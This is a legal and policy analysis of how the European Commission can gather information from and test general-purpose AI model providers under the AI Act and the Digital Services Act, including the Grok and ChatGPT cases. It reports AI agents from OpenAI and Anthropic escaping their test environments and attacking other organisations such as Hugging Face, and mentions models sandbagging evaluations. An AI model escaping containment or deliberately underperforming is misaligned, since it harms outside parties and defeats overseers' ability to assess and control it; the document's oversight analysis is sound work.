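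If the Office agrees, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see the documents, and only for a limited time. The other 57 members would have to vote on an alert using what those three could tell them without disclosing confidential details.

Even these documents do not give the panel access to the model. Members can test a released model as any customer can, with the company's safeguards in place, but they cannot examine a version without safeguards or a model used only internally. The Commission can appoint panel members to run its own tests, but the Commission decides whether to test. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations during the companies' own tests, and outsiders learned the details only when the companies involved disclosed them. The panel could not have warned the Office about those tests beforehand unless an insider had told it.

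## Demanding information from a company

When the Commission suspects a problem, it usually starts by sending the company written questions. Article 67 of the DSA and Article 91 of the AI Act both give it this power, and under both laws a company risks a fine for a misleading answer. The articles differ in whom the Commission may ask and what happens if a company does not answer.

### Who must answer, and what the letter must contain

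Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request information only from the model's provider, who may answer through its EU representative. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to assess the provider's compliance. DSA Article 67, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, lets it request information from the platform and from other businesses and professionals who may reasonably know about the suspected breach, including the platform's auditors.

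The AI Act's narrower rule limits what the Commission can demand about the incidents of summer 2026. Anthropic's models reached the open internet because of a wrong setting at its testing partner, Irregular, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek. A rule like the DSA's would let the Commission demand Irregular's records. Under Article 91 it can ask Anthropic what it knows about Irregular's work, but Irregular can decline to help. Hugging Face, which reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents that attacked it, has no duty to hand over that reconstruction either.

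Both laws require a request for information to state its legal basis, its purpose, the information the Commission wants, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write. Unlike Article 91 of the AI Act, the DSA also requires the Commission to send a copy of each request to the national coordinators.

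The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with a provider before it sends a request, but the provider cannot insist on one. The DSA does not mention a dialogue at this stage, although officials can still talk to a platform first. The AI Office already talks to providers informally, and by 31 July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission on their incidents, according to a Reuters report in The Financial Express.

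In *Orkem* (1989), an antitrust case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can demand facts and documents, even damaging ones, but cannot force a company to admit that it broke the law. The same limit probably applies under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The AI Office can therefore ask how many times a model left its test environment, but probably cannot make the provider say whether its precautions were inadequate.

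### What happens to a company that does not answer

The DSA has two kinds of request for information, while Article 91 of the AI Act has only one. Under the DSA, a simple request is a letter, and a company that ignores it pays no fine. A request by decision is a formal legal act. It must state that the company can challenge it in court, and the Commission can enforce it with penalties that accumulate daily.

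| Type of request | No answer | Late answer | Misleading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, simple request | No fine | No fine | Fine |
| DSA, by decision | Fine and daily penalties | Fine and daily penalties | Fine, and daily penalties until the company corrects it |
| AI Act, models | Fine | Probably a fine | Fine |

The Commission has used the two kinds of DSA request one after the other. In March 2024 it sent questions about generative AI to eight platforms and search engines, as Fast Company's *Europe—worried about AI risks like deepfakes and hallucinations—still has questions* reported. Microsoft's reply about its search engine Bing left out internal documents the Commission wanted. In May the Commission issued a decision demanding them within ten days.

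The AI Office does not need this second step for a model provider, because Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request or answering it misleadingly is "finable on its own", so the Commission does not have to prove any other breach. Article 101 does not mention late answers separately, but a late answer does not fully comply with the request because the deadline is part of it.

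Since the AI Act has no daily penalties for model providers, the Office can only fine a provider that doesn't respond, and only after preliminary findings and proof of intent or negligence. A case against Temu under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies shows how a dispute over information requests can become a separate case. The Commission's provisional view is that Temu failed to comply with several requests for information and documents, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026).

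### The letters of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. A law firm's article on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, gives the date as 29 August. That is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received letters. The 29th was also a Saturday. Commissioner Virkkunen posted on LinkedIn about the Commission's enforcement that weekend, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, and her post may explain the later date.

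The letters covered two subjects:

- **Security.** The Office asked developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models, how they use outside experts to test them and how they monitor them after release.
- **Training data and copyright.** It asked other providers how they comply with EU copyright rules and told them to supply the missing summaries of their training content.

Virkkunen said in an October interview that the security letters went to about 10 companies and the copyright letters to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq's article says that more than 30 companies received the second kind of letter, but that figure is almost certainly the total for both kinds.

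The training-data letters followed months of unsuccessful persuasion. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* described leading developers' disclosures as vague. In March, an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones hesitated to share information, including the mandatory summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). According to Mondaq's article, the recipients of the August letters had not published detailed summaries or taken part in the Office's informal dialogues.

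The security letters also contained guidance on how outside testing should work. Virkkunen has described using outside experts as a duty under the AI Act, but Article 55 requires providers to test their models without saying that outsiders must do it. The demand for independent testers comes from the code of practice. A company that has not signed the code could answer that its own staff did the testing, but would then have to show that those tests were good enough.

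### Whether a "simple request" obliges a reply

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the DSA, a company could ignore a letter with that title without risking a fine. The AI Act now uses the same term for AI systems. Under *Article 75a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a simple request about a system must include a statement that the company has "no obligation to provide the information requested", although a voluntary reply must be correct.

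The August letters oblige their recipients to reply. They went to model providers about their duties under Chapter V of the AI Act, so Article 91 applies, under which the provider "shall supply the information requested". DSA Article 67 uses the same words, so the obligation is clear only from the rules on fines. Under the DSA, a company can be fined for not replying only if the information was requested by decision, while Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines for failing to comply with any Article 91 request. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a German news agency report, also describes the demands to several Chinese companies as binding.

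The history of the July 2026 amendment supports this reading. Agence Europe reported during the negotiations that member states wanted to exempt companies from answering simple requests about AI systems. Lawmakers put that exemption in Article 75a and left Article 91 unchanged.

A company that ignored its August letter could still argue in its defence that the title misled it, particularly if the letter also repeated the "no obligation" wording from Article 75a. The Commission would then struggle to prove negligence. It could avoid the argument by sending a second letter that cites Article 91 and states plainly that the company must answer.

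### From general questions to the incidents

On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed for the first time that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the Office's requests. A few days later, at a summit in Dublin, she said the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring, which were the subjects of the August security letters. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks incidents with AI agents, cites a Euronews report that the Office sent the requests because it found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

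The Office then asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which of them had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that these questions had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, dates them to October. Virkkunen's date is safer because she is the responsible commissioner and spoke three days after the date she gave.

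The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek, which counts two requests to each company. That would be 18 days after the second letter. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

OpenAI and Anthropic might have tried to refuse to provide information by citing the AI Act's exclusion for research and testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the exclusion covers these incidents. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable once a model leaves the test environment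 and affects the EU market. Refusing on this ground would be risky, because the Office needs facts about a test to decide whether the exclusion covers it. A company that answers can still argue later that the Act did not apply.

### Inspections, interviews and orders to keep documents

The DSA gives the Commission several tools for cases where written questions are not enough. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV* reproduces them. The table compares them with the AI Act's rules for models and for the AI systems that the Office supervises.

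| Tool | DSA: platforms | AI Act: models | AI Act: systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Article 68, if the person consents | No specific power | Article 75a, during an inspection |
| On-site inspections | Article 69 | None | Article 75a |
| Orders to keep documents | Article 72 | None | Article 75a |
| Monitoring | Article 72, with access to databases and algorithms | Article 89, in general terms | Article 75a, with access to systems and explanations |

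Fortune (2026) reported just before the powers took effect that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. Article 75a provides this right for AI systems. For models, the Office can invite an engineer to talk, but the engineer can decline. The lack of this right for models makes fairly little difference, since even DSA interviews depend on consent.

The lack of inspections matters more for developers based in the EU, such as Mistral AI, which has its headquarters in Paris. Even an inspection power like the one for AI systems would not let officials into a laboratory in San Francisco. But an American company's European offices may hold useful records, and officials who arrive unannounced can find documents that the company might leave out of a written answer.

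The most serious gap in the AI Office's powers is probably that it cannot order a model provider to keep documents. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission ordered TikTok in December 2024 to preserve data about risks to elections, and opened formal proceedings over the Romanian vote less than two weeks later. For a model provider from outside the EU, Article 54 of the AI Act requires its representative to keep the technical documentation for ten years. That documentation describes the model, but it need not include the logs of a particular test or the messages engineers exchanged when an agent escaped. A provider does not breach Article 91 by routinely deleting such logs before a request arrives, but if it deletes them afterwards, its answer will be incomplete and it risks a fine.

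An order to keep records about the company's chatbot would help only if the same logs covered both the chatbot and the model. Logs from an internal test of a model not yet in any product would be harder to reach this way.

### How requests go wrong

Article 91 of the AI Act covers only information "necessary" for assessing compliance, so a demand for every internal message about safety would invite a legal challenge for being too broad. In 2020 Facebook sued the Commission over an antitrust request for all documents containing certain search terms, which Facebook said included phrases as common as "for free". The General Court dismissed the case in 2023, after nearly three years, but the Commission had to set up a special procedure for sensitive personal documents in the meantime.

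General questions can also delay supervision. In its August security letters, the Office asked how companies tested and monitored their models. More than ten weeks later, it still had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had experienced. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Office had received incident reports but lacked an overall view. A request in August for a list of incidents, with dates, models and affected countries, might have given it that view sooner. However, the Office was writing to about ten developers, and most had not disclosed an escape.

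A company can also answer with far more material than the Office can read. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs to find its three incidents. If the Office demanded the records of every run, its staff would have to repeat a search the company had already done with better tools and better knowledge of its own systems. Fortune reported an expansion of the AI Office by 38 people to monitor AI companies. The Office would probably do better to ask how Anthropic searched the runs, request the full records of the three incidents and check a sample of the rest.

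Some answers may be incomplete because the company itself lacks the information. Virkkunen said that developers are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, and that the Commission learned of some cases from the press. A company that missed an incident despite a careful search was probably not negligent, so it might not be fined for its answer. The Office would then have to learn what was missing from victims, researchers and whistleblowers, or by testing the model itself.

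The model may also change while the company prepares its reply. A well-drafted request can cover later versions from the same pre-training run, because they count as the same model. But the company could truthfully answer questions about the old model while selling a successor from a new run. The Office can reduce this problem by asking about practices that continue from one model to the next, such as how the company isolates its tests and who can stop an agent. To find out what the new model can do, it would have to send another request.

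## Testing the model itself

The AI Office learns from written answers only what a company knows about its model and writes down. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Office test the model itself or have independent experts do it. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). They entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the power to test took effect.

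As of December 2026 the Commission has not announced an evaluation under Article 92. It could have started one without announcing it, because neither the Act nor the implementing regulation requires it to publish the start or the result of a test. According to ECO, Virkkunen said in November that the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations may follow, which suggests that the Office had not started an evaluation by then.

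### Two grounds for a test

The Office may test any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also test a systemic-risk model to investigate systemic risks at EU level. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, a qualified alert from the scientific panel is a typical reason for such an investigation. However, the Office can start one without an alert and without first asking the company for information.

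The Act does not define "insufficient". By 9 November every company that received the August security letters had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Suppose one company replied that it had found no dangerous hacking ability and attached its results. The Office could call this insufficient because it cannot check the results from documents. The company could answer that the Office should first ask for the missing details. For systemic-risk models the Office can avoid this argument by relying on the risk ground, so the condition matters most for less capable models. For example, the Office might want to test whether a mid-sized model reproduces long passages from copyrighted books.

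Models still in development are harder for the AI Office to access. If the Commission holds off during testing, as the official quoted by Punto Informatico said it would, the Office would usually have to wait until a model was released or escaped before it could demand access.

The Office must consult the AI Board before any evaluation but does not have to follow the Board's advice. It may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission then adopts a decision requesting access, which must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and possible fines.

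The company can challenge this decision in the General Court, but a lawsuit does not suspend the deadline unless the court orders it. According to PPC Land (2026), the Dutch business association AI & Partners complained that the Commission's draft gave companies no way to contest the terms of access before they had to comply. The Act's right to be heard, which comes from EU market surveillance law, may already give them a way to do so. It gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority takes a decision, except in urgent cases. It is unclear whether this covers a decision that only demands access, but the rule refers broadly to any "measure, decision or order".

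### What the Commission can demand

Article 92 mentions access through an API (an interface through which other software can use the model) and other technical means, "including source code". Article 2 of the implementing regulation lists these means in more detail. The right-hand column gives examples of what testers could learn from each.

| Access to | What it is | What testers could learn |
|---|---|---|
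| API | The interface that customers' software uses | How the model answers thousands of automated prompts |
| Source code | The programs that train and run the model | How filters and monitoring work |
| Weights | The numbers that make up the trained model | Whether a little extra training removes the safeguards |
| Hosting infrastructure | The servers the model runs on | Whether an agent could get out, or a thief could get in |
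| System state | Probably the instructions, memory and other data in a running session | How behaviour changes when testers alter them |
| Employee-level access | Whatever the company's own staff can use | What internal versions of the model can do |

The Commission's decision must specify which of these it wants and on what conditions. It may also set minimum standards for performance, latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much work it can process in a given time). A serious test can involve thousands of attempts, so without such standards a company could nominally comply while providing a connection too slow for the testers to finish.

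The regulation also requires the provider to keep the access free of constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Obvious examples are rate limits, filters that block dangerous requests, and terms of service that let the provider close an account for attempting a cyberattack.

The text does not specify whether the Commission can demand a version of the model without safeguards. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, asked for this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He argued that testing only the released version can hide the model's underlying capabilities. The final text does not include his wording, but if the company's staff use an unsafeguarded version, the Commission can probably demand it under employee-level access. If no such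 version exists, the Commission probably could not make the company build one. With access to the weights, the Commission's experts could try to remove the safeguards themselves.

When a company shares information in real time or near real time, the Commission sets the method and duration. It may first invite the company to propose another method.

Testing a model depends on the provider's cooperation. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access, but it has no power of inspection, so its officials cannot enter the provider's premises and run the model themselves.

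### Who does the testing

The Office's own staff may run a test, or the Commission may appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 4 of the implementing regulation, the Commission normally publishes a call for expressions of interest with selection criteria. It can turn the responses into a standing list and later pick experts from it without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire testers under the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

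The Commission must check each expert's independence from any AI provider. It looks for shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and for contracts with any provider over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. It must also consider whether the expert has already carried out evaluations for the Commission.

The Commission must take these factors into account, but none of them automatically disqualifies an applicant. For example, if an engineer left an AI company in February 2026 and applied to test a rival's model in December, her employment contract would fall within the 12 months. The Commission would have to weigh it but could still appoint her. If she had left in October 2025, the words "at least" would still let the Commission consider the job.

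Uuk compared the draft with the rules of other EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks for declarations of interest covering the previous five. But because too few people can test these models, and many of them work for the companies that build them, he proposed letting people move straight from industry into testing until August 2028, with stricter rules afterwards. He also wanted to ban experts from joining an AI provider for 12 months after an appointment, so that they would not write friendly reports in the hope of a job. The final regulation has no such ban.

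An appointed expert must declare interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols throughout the appointment. If the provider believes an expert lacks independence or competence, it may send the Commission reasoned observations. The Commission may then end the appointment, but only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove this. Nothing in the regulation pauses the test while the Commission considers them.

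### What industry objected to

The Commission published its draft of these rules on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The most detailed industry objections came from CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, and BSA (2026), a software association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft.

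CCIA Europe wanted the regulation to state that access to a model is a last resort, and that an API is the preferred method where access is necessary. The Act supports this only in part, because it requires the Office to ask for information first when checking compliance but not when investigating a systemic risk. The final text does not mention a last resort and requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which is looser than the "necessary and proportionate" that AI & Partners had proposed. A court would probably still apply the EU's general principle of proportionality, so the Commission would have to explain why it needed the model's weights if API access would have been enough.

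BSA objected most strongly to demands for model weights. It argued that developers must protect the weights from theft, that governments with weaker security might copy the EU's demand, and that anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model for another purpose. It also pointed out that the code of practice lets outside evaluators work through an API or in secure facilities without receiving the weights.

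Testers need to retrain the model, however, because this shows how easily an attacker could remove the safeguards. Uuk gave another reason for deeper access. METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote that its method for testing OpenAI's o3 in 2025 could not rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. Testers who see only the model's answers struggle to tell this from a lack of ability. The final regulation keeps weights on the list. BSA's worry about theft is a good reason to examine them on the company's own servers, which the regulation allows.

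BSA also noted that a provider may not control the servers its model runs on, particularly if other companies host it or anyone can download it. The final text still refers simply to "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model. Article 92 gives the Commission rights against the provider only, so a cloud company could refuse access to the Commission's testers.

CCIA Europe opposed appointing panel members as testers, arguing that the Act does not give the panel this task, but Article 92(2) expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts from the panel. Its concern about impartiality is more serious, because a member who votes for an alert about a model and then tests it is checking her own suspicion. The Commission can avoid this by choosing members who did not work on the alert, although the regulation does not require it to. A company that later faces a fine also has no right to see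 the panel's internal documents.

| Point | Who asked for a change | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between access and purpose | BSA, CCIA Europe | None in the article on access | Access must be "appropriate" to the objectives |
| Employee-level access | BSA, CCIA Europe | Allowed | Allowed |
| Changing the system state | BSA | Allowed | Allowed |
| Dialogue before an access request | BSA | Optional | Optional |
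| Logging | BSA, CCIA Europe | Company may have to "disable and remove" it | Company may have to "disable" it |
| Objecting to an expert | CCIA Europe | No procedure | Reasoned observations |
| Experts' declarations of interests | Uuk | Not required | Required |
| Publishing a summary of results | Uuk | Not required | Not required |
| Minimum length of a test | Uuk | None | None |

Companies gained most on how experts are chosen and supervised. The regulation now also applies Article 78(2) of the Act to experts, which requires adequate cybersecurity and the deletion of data that is no longer necessary. CCIA Europe had asked for both requirements. The Commission kept nearly everything it had proposed on access.

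### The dispute over logging

Companies normally record who uses their models, when, and what they type. Under Article 2(3), the Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access, "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

This power exists because a company could learn from its logs what the testers are looking for. If the experts spent a week asking about one method of growing a dangerous virus, the company could train the model to refuse those questions without addressing similar ones. The next round of tests would then make the model look safer than it is. Uuk supported the power for this reason.

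CCIA Europe replied that companies also use logs to detect intruders. Switching them off could put a company in breach of its cybersecurity duty under Article 55, or of data protection and financial rules. BSA added that a provider without logs cannot verify that testers used their access only for the stated purpose. It proposed that the Commission and the company agree on a logging protocol. CCIA Europe suggested a controlled test environment with logging enabled.

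The final text leaves the power unchanged except that it drops the word "remove", which was in the draft according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. A company can therefore presumably leave its logging software installed and switch it back on after the test.

How much turning off logging during a test weakens a company's security depends on the kind of access testers have. When testers use an API, the company can stop recording their prompts and still record that an authorised account connected, so its security hardly suffers. When testers can reach the weights, a record of any copying may be the only way to detect a theft, and the Commission would find it hard to argue that an honest test requires switching it off. The phrase "to the extent necessary" leaves room to treat the two situations differently. If the company keeps no record,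 the Commission should keep a full one, because the company will otherwise dispute any result that hurts it. The regulation does not explicitly require the Commission to do so.

### How the Commission tests platforms

The Commission can test much of an online platform as an ordinary user. According to an article on Mondaq, it ran its own tests of AliExpress's marketplace and used the results as evidence in the case that led to the company's fine in July 2026. It found that illegal listings stayed online for weeks after someone had reported them, and that sellers could avoid product checks by putting goods in the wrong category and easily get round the authorisation AliExpress required for selling branded goods. The Commission's 2025 preliminary findings against Temu also relied on a mystery-shopping exercise, in which testers buy goods as ordinary customers.

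The DSA also lets the Commission examine parts of a platform that customers cannot see. Under Article 72, it can order a platform to give access to its databases and algorithms and explain them, and it can appoint outside experts to help. During an inspection under Article 69, officials and accompanying experts can ask for explanations of the company's IT systems, algorithms and data handling. In January 2025, the Commission asked X for access to some of its commercial APIs to study how posts spread and how the company moderated them.

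Article 92 of the AI Act goes further than the DSA in one respect, because it can give testers the model's weights and the same access as the company's engineers. But it does not separately require the company to explain what the testers find. If they find a filter they do not understand, the Office may have to send the company a written question under Article 91.

The Office can also pay for access to a released model like any other customer. This may give it all the evidence it needs that a chatbot fails to tell users it is a machine. It is less useful for testing dangerous abilities, because the customer version has all its safeguards and the company may notice and block unusual requests. It is also unclear whether the Office would have to consult the Board first, because Article 92 does not distinguish a formal evaluation from ordinary use of a product.

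Test results are harder to interpret for models than for platforms. If testers find the same unsafe toy on a marketplace a month after reporting it, the marketplace's controls have failed. A model that fails to break into a simulated network may lack the ability, or the testers may have used poor prompts or made too few attempts.

### One evaluation from decision to result

Suppose in January 2027 the Office wants to know whether a systemic-risk model first released in the EU in 2026 can break into a company's network without human help. The provider has replied that it found no such ability in its own tests.

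The Office chooses the systemic-risk ground, so it does not have to show that the reply was insufficient, and consults the Board. In a structured dialogue, the Office learns that the provider gave the model ten attempts at each task, with the safeguards on. The Commission selects two panel members who specialise in cyberattacks and a contractor from its standing list. The contractor declares that she advised a rival developer eight months earlier, but the Commission appoints her anyway. The provider submits observations objecting to her but does not prove its objections.

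The access decision requires the provider to supply an API for the released version, another for an internal version without safeguards, and enough capacity for 2,000 attempts, and to stop recording the testers' prompts. The provider has three weeks to comply and may ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline.

The experts run each of 20 tasks 50 times on both versions. The released version refuses nearly all of them. The other version completes six of the tasks, each in about one attempt in twenty. At that rate, ten attempts at a task have a 60 percent chance of producing no success (0.95 to the power of 10), while fifty attempts have an 8 percent chance. The provider may therefore have reported its results honestly and still missed the ability.

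This result alone does not prove a breach. The Commission would have to argue that ten attempts with the safeguards on were not an adequate test under Article 55. The provider would reply that its safeguards worked, and the next question would be how easily an attacker could get round them. Even so, the Commission would have evidence of a risk that it could not have found in the provider's documents.

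An evaluation like this requires experts whom the Commission can appoint quickly, a secure place to work and tests that both sides regard as meaningful. The Commission can draw on the panel, the 38 extra staff that Fortune reported and outside contractors. In 2025 it invited bids for about 9 million euros of technical assistance on AI safety, including tests for weapons risks, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, as well as software for testing agents.

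Less is publicly known about where the tests would take place. The largest models need so many specialised chips that the experts would probably have to run them on the company's servers, even if they were allowed to work with the weights. Testing there would reduce the risk of theft but make the Commission more dependent on the company. The experts would still need secure computers of their own for prompts, results and any dangerous material the model produces.

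In September 2026 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. The article describes this as a use of Article 55, but the power to demand access is in Article 92. The companies seem to have provided access by agreement. ENISA received Astra about a week after its launch. It received Anthropic's model five months after the company first announced it in April, although Anthropic had agreed to access in principle in June. A decision under Article 92 would set a deadline for access.

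Agreement on the tests may be the hardest condition to meet. The Act sets no pass mark for hacking ability or any other danger. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that access is necessary but not enough, because the companies still largely decide what counts as safe, which results are conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices, so that companies would have to disclose them but would not have to make them in a particular way. In the example, the Office would have known about the ten-attempt limit before it asked for access.

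She also reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. The Commission is looking at something similar. Its *Call for participants* invites experts to contribute to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models, which presumably means testers who work inside a company for an extended period. Article 92 gives the Commission access to a model for a stated purpose and period, so a permanent team would probably need the company's consent.

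## Choosing the law and opening a formal case

Once officials have evidence of a possible breach, they must decide which law to apply. Often only one covers the case. But a chatbot built into a social network is part of a platform and also an AI system that runs on a model, so both laws can cover it. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the clearest example so far.

### Why the Grok case runs under the DSA

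Users of Musk's social network X have been able to use Grok since 2024 to generate text and images and to add context to posts (SCL, *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, 2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, and it produced images of them undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

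The Commission opened a DSA case against X on 26 January 2026. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes two possible breaches. X may have failed to assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its service, such as the spread of illegal images and gender-based violence. It may also have failed to send the Commission a separate risk assessment before introducing Grok functions with a critical impact on those risks. On the same day, the Commission widened its December 2023 case against X to look further at how the platform recommends posts.

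In January 2026 the Commission could use the DSA but not the AI Act. X had been a designated platform since 2023, so Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA already required it to assess and reduce systemic risks. The AI Act did not yet ban tools that digitally undress people, and the Commission's powers over models and AI systems did not start until August.

X could argue that its DSA duties do not cover Grok because Grok is a separate product. X's three annual risk reports never mention Grok. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", which Article 34 also covers. Her argument is strongest for the replies Grok posts publicly on X, because users see them in the same feed as other posts. It is weaker for the separate Grok app, but the Commission's case, as announced, concerns only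 Grok's functions inside X.

X's reports might not have been good enough even if they had included Grok. Vergnolle found that in them X treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of age checks and classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had not decided the case when she wrote on 3 December 2026.

### What the AI Act could add

Since August 2026 the AI Office has supervised Grok, including the separate app, as an AI system because the same group develops both the chatbot and its model. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned AI tools that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. To enforce the ban, the Commission would mainly have to show what the tool does, whereas under the DSA it must show that X managed a risk badly.

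The ban cannot apply to images that Grok made in January, so the DSA remains the better route for those. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best answer when the Commission has yet to enforce the existing ones vigorously. She has a point about Grok inside X, but most "nudification" apps have far fewer than 45 million users in the EU, so the DSA's systemic-risk duties do not apply to them.

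The AI Act's duties for model providers would probably add less. The Act treats a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much smaller image models can also undress people in photographs, so the Commission would have to argue that Grok's model posed this danger because it was unusually capable, which seems unlikely.

Recital 118 of the AI Act also favours using the DSA for a model built into a designated platform. Under the recital, authorities should presume that the provider meets the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. X would have trouble using this presumption, because it depends on risk management under the DSA, and X left Grok out of its risk reports.

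### Whether a company can be fined under both laws

Article 50 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing someone twice in criminal proceedings for the same offence, and the EU courts also apply it to severe administrative fines. The Court of Justice allowed an exception in *bpost* (2022), where Belgium's postal regulator and then its competition authority had fined the postal company bpost over the same discounts. The Court accepted that two authorities may punish the same conduct if the laws have different legitimate aims, clear rules let the company foresee both cases, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the total penalty is no harsher than the conduct deserves.

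The Commission could probably meet most of these conditions. The DSA regulates how a platform manages its risks, while the AI Act regulates the safety of a product. The Commission makes both decisions, and under recital 32 of the July 2026 amendment it should already take account of earlier fines. A long gap between the two cases would be harder to defend, and so would poor coordination, since officials need the company's consent to use evidence from one case in the other.

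Article 99 of the AI Act, on fines for AI systems, requires authorities to consider fines the company has already received under other laws for the same act. Article 101, on fines for model providers, does not mention such fines and refers only to proportionality in general.

The Charter does not protect a company that breaks the two laws through different acts. If Grok produced illegal images on X in January and the separate app did so in December, the Commission could treat these as separate breaches. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* predicts that company lawyers will have substantial work finding where the two laws overlap and where their requirements might conflict.

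### ChatGPT, the first chatbot designated under the DSA

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, its first designation of a chatbot, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The Commission described ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can also search the web, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. Grok has no designation of its own, so the Commission can apply the DSA's systemic-risk rules to Grok only through X.

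The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the services until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. In December 2026, the AI Act already requires OpenAI to assess the systemic risks of its newer models, but the DSA does not yet require it to assess those of ChatGPT. X was in the reverse position in January 2026.

Many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search, and it is unsettled how far the DSA will cover them. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. They argue that OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function as a "related system". Even if it does not have to, they think Article 34 lets the Commission examine how the model's training and design affect the information ChatGPT's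 search gives people.

From January the Commission will be able to choose between the two laws for some problems. If ChatGPT gives voters false information about an election, the DSA fits better, because its Article 34 explicitly covers elections. Vermeulen and Lemoine also point out that the DSA will give vetted researchers a right of access to OpenAI's data. The AI Act is the only plausible route for the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were running in an internal test, not answering users of a search engine.

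### What opening a case changes

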